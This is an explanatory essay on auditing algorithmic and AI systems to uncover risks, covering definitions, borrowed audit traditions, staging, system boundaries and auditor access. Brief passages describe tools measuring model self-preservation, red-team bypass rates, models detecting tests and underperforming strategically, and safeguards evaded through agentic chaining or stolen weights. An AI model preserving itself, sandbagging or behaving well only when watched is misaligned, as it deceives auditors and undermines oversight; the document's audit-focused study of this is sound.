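# Auditing algorithmic systems to uncover risks before harm occurs

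## What a risk-uncovering audit is

A risk-uncovering audit is a systematic, documented examination of an algorithmic system to find out how it could hurt people, if possible before it does. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a company plans to install a smile detector in photo booths so that they take the picture when the customer smiles. Before launch, an audit team examines this seemingly low-risk product and asks whom it would fail. The team's answer includes autistic people, who may show pleasure differently, and people whose culture has other norms about smiling for a photograph. An overall accuracy figure for the detector would not have revealed the risk to either group.

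### Systems, harms and risks

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, decides or generates, together with its data, its interface, the people who operate it and the setting in which they use it. The definition includes the setting because much of the danger comes from it. Members of Microsoft's red team, a group that deliberately tries to make systems fail, point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that the same language model can help a novelist or summarise patient records, and that far more is at stake with the patient records. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "model" for the components apart from any use, and "system" for a model placed in an application.

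Harm is damage to a person, a group or a society, such as a lost job, a wrong diagnosis or a service that some people cannot use. A risk is a possible harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity. Auditors often have to assess harm indirectly. For example, they can observe how much content about self-harm a platform shows to a teenager, but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cautions that the spread of such content does not by itself prove an effect on anyone's mental health.

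### Compliance audits, impact assessments and benchmarks

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks a system or a company against requirements fixed in advance. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of the automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have performed such audits, explain how they work in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The auditor breaks the law down into conditions, checks each one against evidence, and gives a verdict such as pass or fail. The system must satisfy every condition to pass. In their version for New York, the audited company does the testing and the auditor judges the quality of the evidence it submits, so the auditor can complete the audit without running the hiring tool.

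Meßmer and Degeling expected something similar under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services and to pay outside auditors to check that the platforms meet their duties. They predicted that the auditors would mainly check whether a platform had carried out and documented its risk assessment, and would spend less effort on whether the assessment was valid.

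A risk-uncovering auditor starts without a finished list of criteria. Given the same hiring tool, this auditor asks how it could hurt an applicant, and then whether it does. If the legal criteria cover only sex and race, a tool that marks down everyone with an employment gap after an illness can pass a compliance audit. A risk-uncovering audit is meant to find this kind of problem, but its outcome is less definite. Lam and colleagues insist on a definite outcome because regulators, customers and the public need something to act on. A risk-uncovering audit produces a documented set of risks, with evidence for each, but does not settle whether an employer may use the tool.

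People who write an impact assessment list and prioritise the effects a system may have on individuals and institutions if it comes into use. They often do this early, while the design can still change. Meßmer and Degeling contrast this broad assessment with a narrower technical audit, in which the auditor tests a hypothesis on a dataset or within the system itself. Their own method combines the two. A risk-uncovering audit needs both, because auditors use the assessment to identify possible risks and then test which of them are real.

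A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models on a property chosen in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against confusing benchmarking with their own work, since a benchmark can cover only the harms its makers had in mind. For example, when newer language models seemed likely to be more persuasive than older chatbots, someone had to think through what a criminal might do with persuasion before anyone could write a test for it. Scores can be hard to interpret even for familiar harms. A review cited in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that 21.7% of the benchmarks it examined did not define the phenomenon they were supposed to measure.

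### Who audits, and when

A developer that examines its own system conducts a first-party audit. If it hires a contractor, the audit is second-party. In a third-party audit, outsiders with no contract with the developer examine the system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinctions, and the DSA allows for all three kinds of auditor: platforms assess their own risks, paid firms check their compliance, and regulators and approved researchers investigate from outside.

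Access and independence tend to pull apart. A developer's own staff can have white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, such as its weights and activations, and they can read the design documents as well. Outsiders often have only black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Raji and colleagues argue from this that an internal team can find risks that no outsider could see. But the internal team works for a company with a product to ship. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. (They use "third-party" more loosely, for independent auditors who may work under contract and see confidential material. Under the definitions above, an auditor with such a contract is second-party.)

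Access also determines when auditors can examine a system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that outsiders can take part before release only if the developer invites them or the law requires it. Auditors working before release have to imitate the use they expect, while those working afterwards can examine what the system actually did. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI systems before release and that the developers then addressed them. Auditors also measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race in a proposed method of ranking patients for kidney transplants during years of debate over its design, according to HASTAC's review of the book *Auditing AI* (2026).

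Much of the published evidence, however, comes from systems already in use. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about American abortion law and compared thousands of answers with the law in each state. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) reports that about 78% of the answers were accurate on average, but accuracy ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was lower where the restrictions were greater. The team estimated that over 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time, but nobody counted how many acted on it. The chatbots were already answering such questions when the audit began. In cases like this, "before harm occurs" can only mean before the harm spreads to more people or recurs in the next version.

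### Disagreement over the word "audit"

Not everyone would call all of these activities audits. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, done for accountability, so that someone can judge the system and act on that judgement. They count a team inside the company as independent if it is separate from the engineers who built the system. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adopts their definition and also allows for internal audits. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" is the better word when a product team checks its own product.

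Definitions of an audit differ more sharply on access. Brundage and colleagues define the auditing of leading AI developers as verifying a company's safety claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Lam and colleagues also require formal access, and say that critics who probe a system from outside are not, by convention, conducting audits. Metaxa takes nearly the opposite view, describing an AI audit as a way to learn how a system works without access to its internals and typically without the company's consent. The abortion-law study therefore clearly fits Metaxa's definition but does not count as an audit under Lam and colleagues' definition.

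The strict definitions guard against a real danger, which Meßmer and Degeling call "audit-washing", where a company uses the good name of audits to legitimise what it was already doing. But excluding insiders would rule out most of the people able to examine a system before release, and requiring privileged access would rule out many of those with the least reason to go easy on the company. The broad usage therefore seems better for finding risks, provided that auditors state who did the work, who paid for it and what access they had. Under this usage, a risk-uncovering audit is defined by its aim and method, and any of these parties can conduct one.

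Birhane and colleagues' outline of an audit suggests how auditors can compare a system with stated expectations even when nobody has thought of the failure in advance. It places the discovery of harms before the choice of standards. The auditors of the photo booth, for example, can first notice that some customers do not smile on cue, and then write down that the camera should work for them too.

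### Risk exploration and risk determination

Risk exploration means searching for possible failures, including ones nobody has listed. Risk determination means testing whether a suspected failure occurs, how often and how badly. For the photo booth, an auditor might explore risks by interviewing a wide range of customers about how they pose, and test a suspected failure by having 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic customers use the booth and comparing how often the camera fires.

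The terms "exploration" and "determination" come from Davis, Martin and Moon (2026). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews 58 documents about audits of how AI systems fit together with their parts, their surroundings and one another. In these documents, exploration can involve many kinds of people, including users, and produces sets of questions or comparisons between the AI and human experts. Determination usually falls to developers and specialists, who have the access or knowledge to set a threshold, and produces numbers or verdicts. The outputs of determination were much more common. Quantitative metrics appeared in 53.4% of the documents and pass/fail or similar outcomes in 34.5%, while question sets appeared in 17.2% and comparative analyses in 5.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an approach instead of applying an existing one, so these figures describe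 how researchers design audits better than what auditors do in practice.

Two tools from the AI developer Anthropic illustrate the division of labour. Petri is an auditing agent, an AI model that tests another model. It holds many varied conversations with the model under test, scores them on many kinds of behaviour and flags anything worrying. Bloom starts from a single behaviour that a researcher has described, such as a model trying to preserve itself, and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour appears. In Anthropic's published comparison of 16 models, each set of tests had 100 conversations, and the main result was the share that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

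Finding failures and measuring how often they occur call for different methods. Auditors searching for failures do well to follow unusual leads, change tactics when an attempt fails and spend the most time where the system seems weakest. These habits make measurements unreliable, because the failures found are not a representative sample of those users will meet, and their number depends on how hard the auditors tried. Suppose that a forbidden request gets past a chatbot's safeguards on 5% of attempts. A red team that tries each request once will record a success rate of about 5%. If another team tries each request ten times and counts a success when any attempt works, it will record 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same chatbot, assuming the attempts are independent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions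 about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity. Red-teaming is still useful for finding failures, because one successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible.

Auditors who only measure can miss risks they didn't already suspect, even if they measure well. Bloom, for example, can give a researcher a usable rate for self-preservation, but the researcher has to name that behaviour first.

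### Reliable and reproducible findings

A finding is reliable if the same auditors get it again when they repeat the test on an unchanged system. For example, a team asks a chatbot the same 100 legal questions on three different days and counts 22, 24 and 23 wrong answers.

A finding is reproducible if other auditors can obtain it by following the record of the audit. For example, the finding that a system gave 23 wrong answers is reproducible if a second team gets the same count using only the first team's published questions, settings and marking rules.

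A finding can be reliable without being reproducible. If the first team never wrote down how it marks half-right answers, it may keep counting about 23 errors while the second team counts 35. Agreement between the teams does not make a finding true either, since both will be wrong if their answer key misstates the law.

Anthropic addressed reliability in its use of Bloom by running each set of tests three times and reporting the spread of the results. For reproducibility, it relies on a configuration file, called a seed, that holds the description of the behaviour, any example conversations and the other settings, and it asks researchers to cite the seed with every result. Bloom normally writes new scenarios on each run, so another team that uses the seed repeats the procedure but not the same test.

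The condition that the system be unchanged can be hard to meet. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts its model or the surrounding software and as users change their behaviour. If a later auditor gets a different number, the first audit may have been wrong or the system may have changed, and without a record of the exact version tested there may be no way to tell which.

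## What these audits take from earlier kinds of audit

Algorithm auditors have borrowed methods from earlier audits of landlords, company accounts, aircraft and computer networks. Each method depends on assumptions about the thing it examines, and some of those assumptions don't hold for a ranking algorithm or a chatbot.

### Discrimination testing

The researchers who first proposed "algorithm audits" took the name mainly from social science, not accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. When these studies are done in person, researchers send matched testers, such as a Black and a white applicant with similar incomes, to ask about the same flat. If landlords regularly treat the two differently, race is the likely reason.

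That inference depends on the testers being alike in everything except race. Researchers match them for height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hair, and train them for days, but two people always differ in other ways. The testers also know what the study is about, and may act in ways that produce the result they expect. Testers are expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can distort the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by sending out CVs instead of people.

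Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly chose one CV to carry a name far more common among Black Americans than white Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other a name with the opposite pattern, such as Emily Walsh. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but did not seem so to many of the people they asked.

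Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The researchers assigned names to CVs at random, so only the name can explain the gap. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight extra years of work experience. A stronger CV raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they measured invitations to interview and not jobs or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that many people find work through friends instead of newspapers.

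Ten years later, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to online platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later used to sell other airlines' flights too. American's staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they made one of the airline's own flights appear first, even when it was longer and more expensive. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

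Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for a modern platform. Its code is too complicated for anyone to find discrimination just by reading it, and the results also depend on each user's data. Audit studies avoided this problem, since Bertrand and Mullainathan had not needed to know how any employer made decisions. An auditor could vary one thing about a user, keep the rest the same and compare the results. Latanya Sweeney had already taken a similar approach to Google's advertisements. According to teaching slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, she reported in 2013 that the advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

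Audit studies of housing and hiring estimate how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords or employers. In the CV study, researchers sent at most four applications for each job advertisement, far too few to show that a particular employer discriminated. An algorithm audit usually examines one company, which may hold most of the market. Google's share of web searches, for example, was as high as 98% in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compared the work to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and expected organised opposition from the companies being audited.

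Sandvig's team also expected legal trouble. Audit studies work only if the people under test don't know about them, so researchers deceive those people and waste their time. The research community accepts this only when the question is important enough. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants a letter falsely claiming that he had got food poisoning there. Some owners suspected that the letter was false and complained, and two dozen restaurants sued. Online, the same kind of deception could also break a platform's terms of service and, as American law stood in 2014, perhaps the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One member of the team received legal advice that automatically collecting data from websites was almost certainly illegal under that act. The team proposed changing the rules so that outsiders could audit platforms in the public interest.

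The bigger difficulty with using matched tests to uncover risks is that auditors must already suspect a problem before they can design the test. The method therefore works well for risk determination but poorly for risk exploration.

Researchers have since applied the name "audit" to a wider range of problems and designs. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms that affect the public. Of these, 21 were mainly concerned with discrimination, and 29 looked for distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets. A study of distortion may have no pair of matched applicants to compare, and the auditor has to decide what an undistorted set of results would look like.

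### Financial and quality auditing

Accountants and quality inspectors start from a written definition of an audit. The international standard definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in *Audit*, describes a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. The auditor must not be responsible for the thing under audit. ERA's *Audit evidence* defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The labels first-, second- and third-party audit also come from this tradition.

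Financial auditors have the most developed rules about keeping records, which they call working papers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets these rules for audits of listed companies. Under its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the papers what the team did, when, and what it found and concluded. The papers must also show who did the work and who reviewed it, and a spoken explanation alone cannot fill a gap in them. The team must keep any significant evidence against its own conclusion, along with a record of any disagreement among its members. It must retain everything for seven years. It may add to the file later, with a name, a date and a reason, but may not delete anything.

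The standard also requires an auditor who checks a sample of a company's invoices to record how to find the same ones again, for example by noting that the sample began with invoice 452 and took every 40th invoice after it. This is close to what a reproducible finding requires. But unlike an invoice on file, a chatbot's answer to the same question may change each time, so a second auditor who repeats the recorded questions may still get different answers.

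Raji and colleagues borrow the idea of a document trail from finance and medicine. They also borrow finance's principle that internal auditors should have free access to a company's people and records. They recall that when companies started to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept working by hand, "around the computer". After a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation in the 1970s and a new law against foreign bribery, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine the systems themselves. An outsider with only black-box access to an algorithm works as the early auditors did, without examining the system itself.

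Brundage and colleagues also draw a warning about independence from finance. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise less than that. A company that advertises a clean AI audit could easily create the same misunderstanding.

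Earlier kinds of audit are least helpful as a model for choosing criteria. Two accountants who disagree about how to record a lease can consult the same rules. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues observed that there was no such "accounting standard" for algorithms, and this is still largely true. When Lam and colleagues audited hiring tools under New York's law, the law explicitly required only one analysis, a comparison of how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. They wrote 14 criteria of their own, and another firm could reasonably have written different ones. Eight of the criteria covered that comparison, three covered who in the company is accountable for the risk of bias, and three covered the company's own risk assessment.

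*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reviews several newer standards that partly cover this area. ISO/IEC 42001, under which Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified, concerns whether a company has processes for managing AI. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for outside evaluators, covers their independence, their access and the transparency of their work. American banking regulators have long told banks how to manage the risks of their statistical models, but the 2026 revision of their guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. None of these documents specifies, for example, how many wrong answers about abortion law are too many. Developers test heavily for dangerous capabilities, but even there, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that assessors design their studies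 differently because they lack technical standards, which makes the results hard to compare.

Unlike a compliance auditor, an auditor looking for risks can work without a standard. But the auditor then has to defend the expectation the system was judged against as well as the evidence, and a company that dislikes the finding can dispute either.

### Safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices look for failures before anyone is hurt. In a hazard analysis, they go through a design, ask at each step what could go wrong and what would follow, and change the design to make the failure rarer or less harmful. Failure mode and effects analysis, a common form, lists the ways each part can fail. Raji and colleagues built their five-stage framework for internal audits partly from such tools. They suggest that an audit team ask product staff "what could go wrong" and record the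 answers in a risk register. They also recommend checklists, but advise against yes-or-no questions because people can answer them without thinking.

These audits take from medical devices the idea of intended use, which determines how much scrutiny a device needs. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a brain implant in the highest. Device makers also keep a design history file, which includes a hazard analysis that they must update whenever they discover a new risk.

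Rare failures matter in this field because they add up. Aviation engineers work to a limit of one failure per billion hours of use for critical systems. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations will do so about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

Engineers also learned to audit how parts fit together, since parts that work well separately can fail in combination. Davis and colleagues trace such "system integration audits" in aerospace back to the 1960s. The auditors look for faults such as steps that happen in the wrong order, a safety margin that shrinks when someone adds a component, and a warning that never reaches the person who needs it. They must be independent outsiders, follow a traceable process set by a standard, and test at the level where the fault could occur, which means testing the whole system for system-wide faults.

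The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when these checks fail. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to two failures of integration. Boeing put updated control software into service without adequately reviewing how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and the pilots, who were also part of the system, had not learned how to counter the resulting errors. Brundage and colleagues also point to a lack of independence, because regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

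An auditor who had examined only the software, or only the pilots' training records, could have missed the danger. Most checks of AI systems are similarly narrow. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which over 57% of the measures for responsible AI applied to the model alone and only 3% to the full system. They also describe a problem that no test of a model would reveal. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company could appeal only through an online form.

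Safety engineers rely on traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from its source through the design to the finished part. AI developers often cannot do this. Raji and colleagues note that developers may never have written the requirements down, and that a model mixes its data sources so thoroughly that any change can affect the whole model. Retraining a model to give better medical answers may also change its answers about law, so it is harder to work out what needs a new test than it is after replacing a valve. The parts of an AI system also often belong to different companies, so a business that builds a service on someone else's model may have no way to inspect the component most likely to fail.

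Another weakness of hazard analysis, in AI and elsewhere, is that people can list only the failures they can imagine. Raji and colleagues mention the criticism that governance based only on risk did not anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. They therefore want people from the groups a system could affect to take part in the review, because those people may see dangers that the engineers do not.

### Security testing

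Penetration testers try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. An ordinary security inspection might confirm that the company has a password policy, but a penetration tester tries to get in anyway, often by combining weaknesses that look harmless separately. For instance, a public staff list and a poorly designed password-reset page may together give access to an employee's account. The testers report the route, the company closes it, and the testers try again. Brundage and colleagues value this way of attacking a system while cooperating with its owner, and recommend it for auditing the security of AI systems and their potential for misuse. Red teams work in much the same way.

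In a bug bounty, a company promises to pay any outsider who finds and reports a flaw, so the search can continue after the hired testers have finished. Raji and colleagues think algorithm auditing has become similar in spirit, since outsiders look for faults in products that companies have already released.

Of the four traditions, security testing is the best suited to finding failures that nobody has listed. However, it assumes that people will recognise a failure when they see one, as they would if a stranger could read a customer's bank statements. Some AI failures are this obvious, such as a chatbot handing over a private document. But many of the harms that concern algorithm auditors are patterns across many people, and any single case may look harmless.

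Sandvig and colleagues give an example from YouTube. In 2012 some women found that they could earn more from advertising by labelling their videos as responses to popular ones, often about news or politics, and using their cleavage as the preview image. YouTube's algorithm could have recommended such a video to one viewer for any number of reasons. The worry was that people interested in politics would routinely be shown these videos, and only a systematic study could establish that, not a bounty hunter's single screenshot. No law forbade the result, so the company would first have had to agree that it was a fault.

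Repairs can differ too. A programmer who closes a security hole can often test whether the same attack still works. If a hiring tool ranks women lower, correcting one biased result leaves the pattern in place. To check a fix, the developer has to measure the rankings again across many applicants.

### Systems that change, accept any input and may detect a test

All four traditions audit things that change, but usually slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. Online platforms and AI models can change every week. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), Metaxa, Park and colleagues point out that the content algorithms select is itself short-lived, so an auditor may be unable to see again what a user saw yesterday. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of leading AI systems were one-off "snapshots" as of December 2025, and that companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders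 access to reassess the risk. Continuous monitoring, which is used in finance, healthcare and environmental regulation, offers a partial answer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) leaves the question of how to apply those fields' principles to AI for future research.

Older audits assumed that the auditor could ask an engineer why the system works as it does, and faster development also weakens that assumption. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. One OpenAI researcher has said that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the engineers' understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, development of that piece would stop until they could.

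Open-ended input makes it harder to say how much an audit has covered. A financial auditor can number every invoice and draw a sample from the list. Bertrand and Mullainathan could define an applicant by a name, an address and a page of qualifications, though even ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations. A chatbot accepts any text in any order over a long conversation, so nobody can list all the conversations it might have. Auditors can report what share of their test conversations went wrong, but to estimate the share in real use, they have to know or guess how people will use the system.

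The last difference is that some AI models may be able to tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. People could always do this. Some of the New York restaurateurs saw through the professor's letter, and an employer who suspected a discrimination study could have called every applicant back. But an aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and engineers' test methods rely on this. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be more likely to underperform strategically, and the worst risks from deliberately deceptive output to grow. Financial auditors already distinguish error from fraud, but they look for fraud among the people who run the company. An auditor of a model that may recognise tests also has to ask whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

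## Planning the stages, the boundary of the system and the auditors' access

Before testing anything, auditors have to decide what order to work in, how much of the system to examine and what access to ask for. Few follow a common plan. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

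### Audits in stages

Raji and colleagues wrote their five stages for an internal team that examines a company's product before launch. Meßmer and Degeling wrote their four steps for any kind of auditor examining recommender systems, which choose what a platform's users see. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted 390 audit tools, such as software, checklists and incident databases, into seven stages by the work each tool supports. They did not intend these stages as a procedure for auditors to follow.

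The table matches the stages by purpose. The last column gives examples of what the tools provide, because Ojewale and colleagues do not require any particular documents.

| Job | Raji and colleagues | Meßmer and Degeling | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to examine and whom it could harm | Scoping: ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | Plan: profile of the platform, list of people to involve | Harms discovery: incident reports, lists of systems in use |
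| Decide what to test for | Mapping: map of the system and the people involved, interview notes, first list of possible failures | Define scenarios: ranked list of testable risk scenarios | Standards identification and management: principles, checklists |
| Gather evidence | Artifact collection: checklist of documents, model cards, datasheets | Part of the "measure" step | Transparency infrastructure: access run by the company. Data collection: records gathered independently |
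| Test | Testing: results of adversarial tests, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Measure: results for each chosen scenario | Performance analysis: error rates, fairness measures |
| Report | Reflection: final risk analysis, design history file, summary report | Evaluate: audit report with recommended fixes | Audit communication: charts of the data |
| Act on the report | Still in reflection: plan for fixing problems, written with the engineers | Later audits can check whether the fixes worked | Advocacy: community organising, legal help |
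| Access assumed | Staff, documents and the system itself | Depends on the auditor; outsiders may have only public data | Ranges from company interfaces to data collected without the company's help |

In both procedures, auditors consider who could be hurt before they measure anything. Raji and colleagues advise the team to have hardly any contact with the system during scoping. In one of their invented examples, the team audits a tool that screens families for child abuse. During the mapping stage, the team works out that a false alarm could separate a family that would have recovered, and that a missed case could end in a child's death. When testing begins, the team therefore knows to measure the two kinds of error separately.

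The documents from one stage help auditors plan the next. A model card describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes a dataset in a similar way. In the photo booth example, the datasheet for the training photographs shows that 77.8% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under, which gives the team a reason to test the smile detector on older customers. If a document is missing, internal auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or write it themselves, but outside auditors can only note that it is missing.

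What happens after the report depends on the auditors' power. Inside a company, the auditors and engineers agree on a plan for fixing the problems, and managers can use it to decide whether to launch. The photo booth company could retrain the detector on more varied faces, or leave it off unless a customer turns it on. The child-abuse tool might have to be cancelled. Outside auditors cannot order a repair, so Ojewale and colleagues include advocacy as a stage. They found only about a dozen tools that supported advocacy and two that helped auditors communicate their results, compared with more than 180 for setting or managing standards and more than 110 for analysing performance.

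Raji and colleagues illustrate their procedure with invented clients, and Meßmer and Degeling draw an example from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok. Neither paper tests whether auditors who work in stages find more risks than those who don't. The clearer benefit of working in stages is that a later auditor can see what the first team considered, tested and left out.

### Drawing the boundary

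The boundary of a system separates the parts that auditors will examine from those they will leave out. Auditors can draw it by following a single case from the data that enters the system to the person affected, noting each part and who controls it. In a hospital, for example, a commercial language model might summarise patients' records, another AI system might use the summaries to predict which patients are in danger, and doctors might use the predictions to decide whom to treat first. A narrow audit would cover only the prediction model, while a wide one would also cover the records, the summaries, the screen the doctors look at and what the doctors do next.

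Davis and colleagues looked for audits with a wide boundary. To find the 58 documents in their review, they gathered 4,259, most of them from six databases that they searched in November 2024. They removed duplicates and retracted papers, and three reviewers screened the rest. They sorted the connections that the audits examined into three "integration sites", all of which exist in the hospital:

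- Inter-component integration connects the parts of a single system. If software garbles the units in a blood test before passing it to the prediction model, the prediction may be wrong even though the model works perfectly.
- System-environment integration connects a system with the people and institutions around it. Doctors may follow a correct prediction too slowly, or trust a wrong one over their own judgement.
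- Multi-system integration connects two or more AI systems. If the language model leaves a drug allergy out of its summary, the prediction model has no way to take the allergy into account.

Of the 58 documents, 87.9% dealt with the data that enters a system, but only 51.7% dealt with the setting where people use it. The audits covered connections between AI systems least completely. Auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the finished product separately, and the companies behind them rarely worked together to trace a failure from one to the other.

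Davis and colleagues also identified four functions of these audits: risk exploration, risk determination, coordination (arranging who does what) and procedural regularity (making the steps repeatable). Few documents contained outputs for the last two. Lists of audit tasks appeared in 6.9%, summaries or reports in 19.0%, and standards or certificates in 3.4%.

Even in this selected group, many authors equated a model's performance with that of the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite a study presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, which measured only the models. Of the 33 qualities assessed across the 58 documents, just three were specific to integration: compatibility between parts (10.3% of documents), completeness (8.6%), and oversight, meaning clear authority over decisions (6.9%). The review covered only documents in English, mostly from academic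 databases, so companies may be doing more of this work than it found.

Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a whole from one part an "abstraction error", and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor may test a company's safe public chatbot while its staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when other software runs it through a long series of steps. If thieves steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they can run it without the safeguards on the public version. The error can also overstate risk, since strong controls may make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

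Online platforms have the same problem because they run on several algorithms. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay. Separate teams may change these features at different times. Buttons can matter too. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, and its algorithms came to give each reaction five times the weight of a "like". Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and after Facebook reversed it, users received less problematic content. An auditor who left the buttons outside the system's boundary would have missed part of the cause.

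However, a system and its surroundings affect each other, so with a wide boundary it is harder to trace a harm to its cause than it is between a dataset and a model. Auditors may also have to narrow the boundary because they lack access. Researchers who audited the hiring company Pymetrics, for example, limited their work to one product because they could not get access to the others. For finding risks, it seems best to begin with everything between the data and the people affected, then record each part left out and why. A reader of the hospital's audit would then know that, say, nobody had tested the summaries.

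### Who belongs on the team

No single profession can examine all of this. Meßmer and Degeling want researchers, users, civil society groups and representatives of affected people to take part in every audit, whoever runs it. They point out that some people harmed by a platform may never use it. If an audit concerns self-harm videos, a psychologist can help turn a broad worry about mental health into something testable, and a data specialist can work out how to measure it. A youth worker may know of a danger that neither of them has considered.

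The company's developers know what data they used to train a model, and its researchers who study the platform's users may already have looked into the problem. Meßmer and Degeling also recommend including the "integrity team", whose job is to protect users. Lawyers are needed when the audit is part of a regulator's inspection.

In the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, developers took part in 46.6% of the audits, domain experts in 44.8% and end users in 39.7%. One study of medical imaging recommends that a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reviewing every case the AI got wrong. The data scientist can find the errors, but the radiologist can better judge which would have endangered a patient.

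Nearly two-thirds of the documents describe shared responsibility for the audit, often without making clear who leads it or answers for the result. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by having a lead auditor who can bring in specialists, for example in biosafety, but remains responsible for the conclusions.

Who pays for an audit also matters. Critics of the Pymetrics audit objected that the researchers had accepted money from the company and kept to technical questions. Meßmer and Degeling therefore advise third-party auditors to think carefully before including a platform's staff on the team. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. Some practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed worried that auditors might use affected people as tokens. They wanted participants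 to receive fair pay and to have a say in both the audit and the system's development.

### What each kind of access can reveal

With black-box access, auditors can show how often a chatbot gets the law wrong, but they usually can't tell whether the model or a filter around it caused the errors. They may miss a dangerous ability that only skilled testers could bring out, and they can't examine a version of the model that the company hasn't released.

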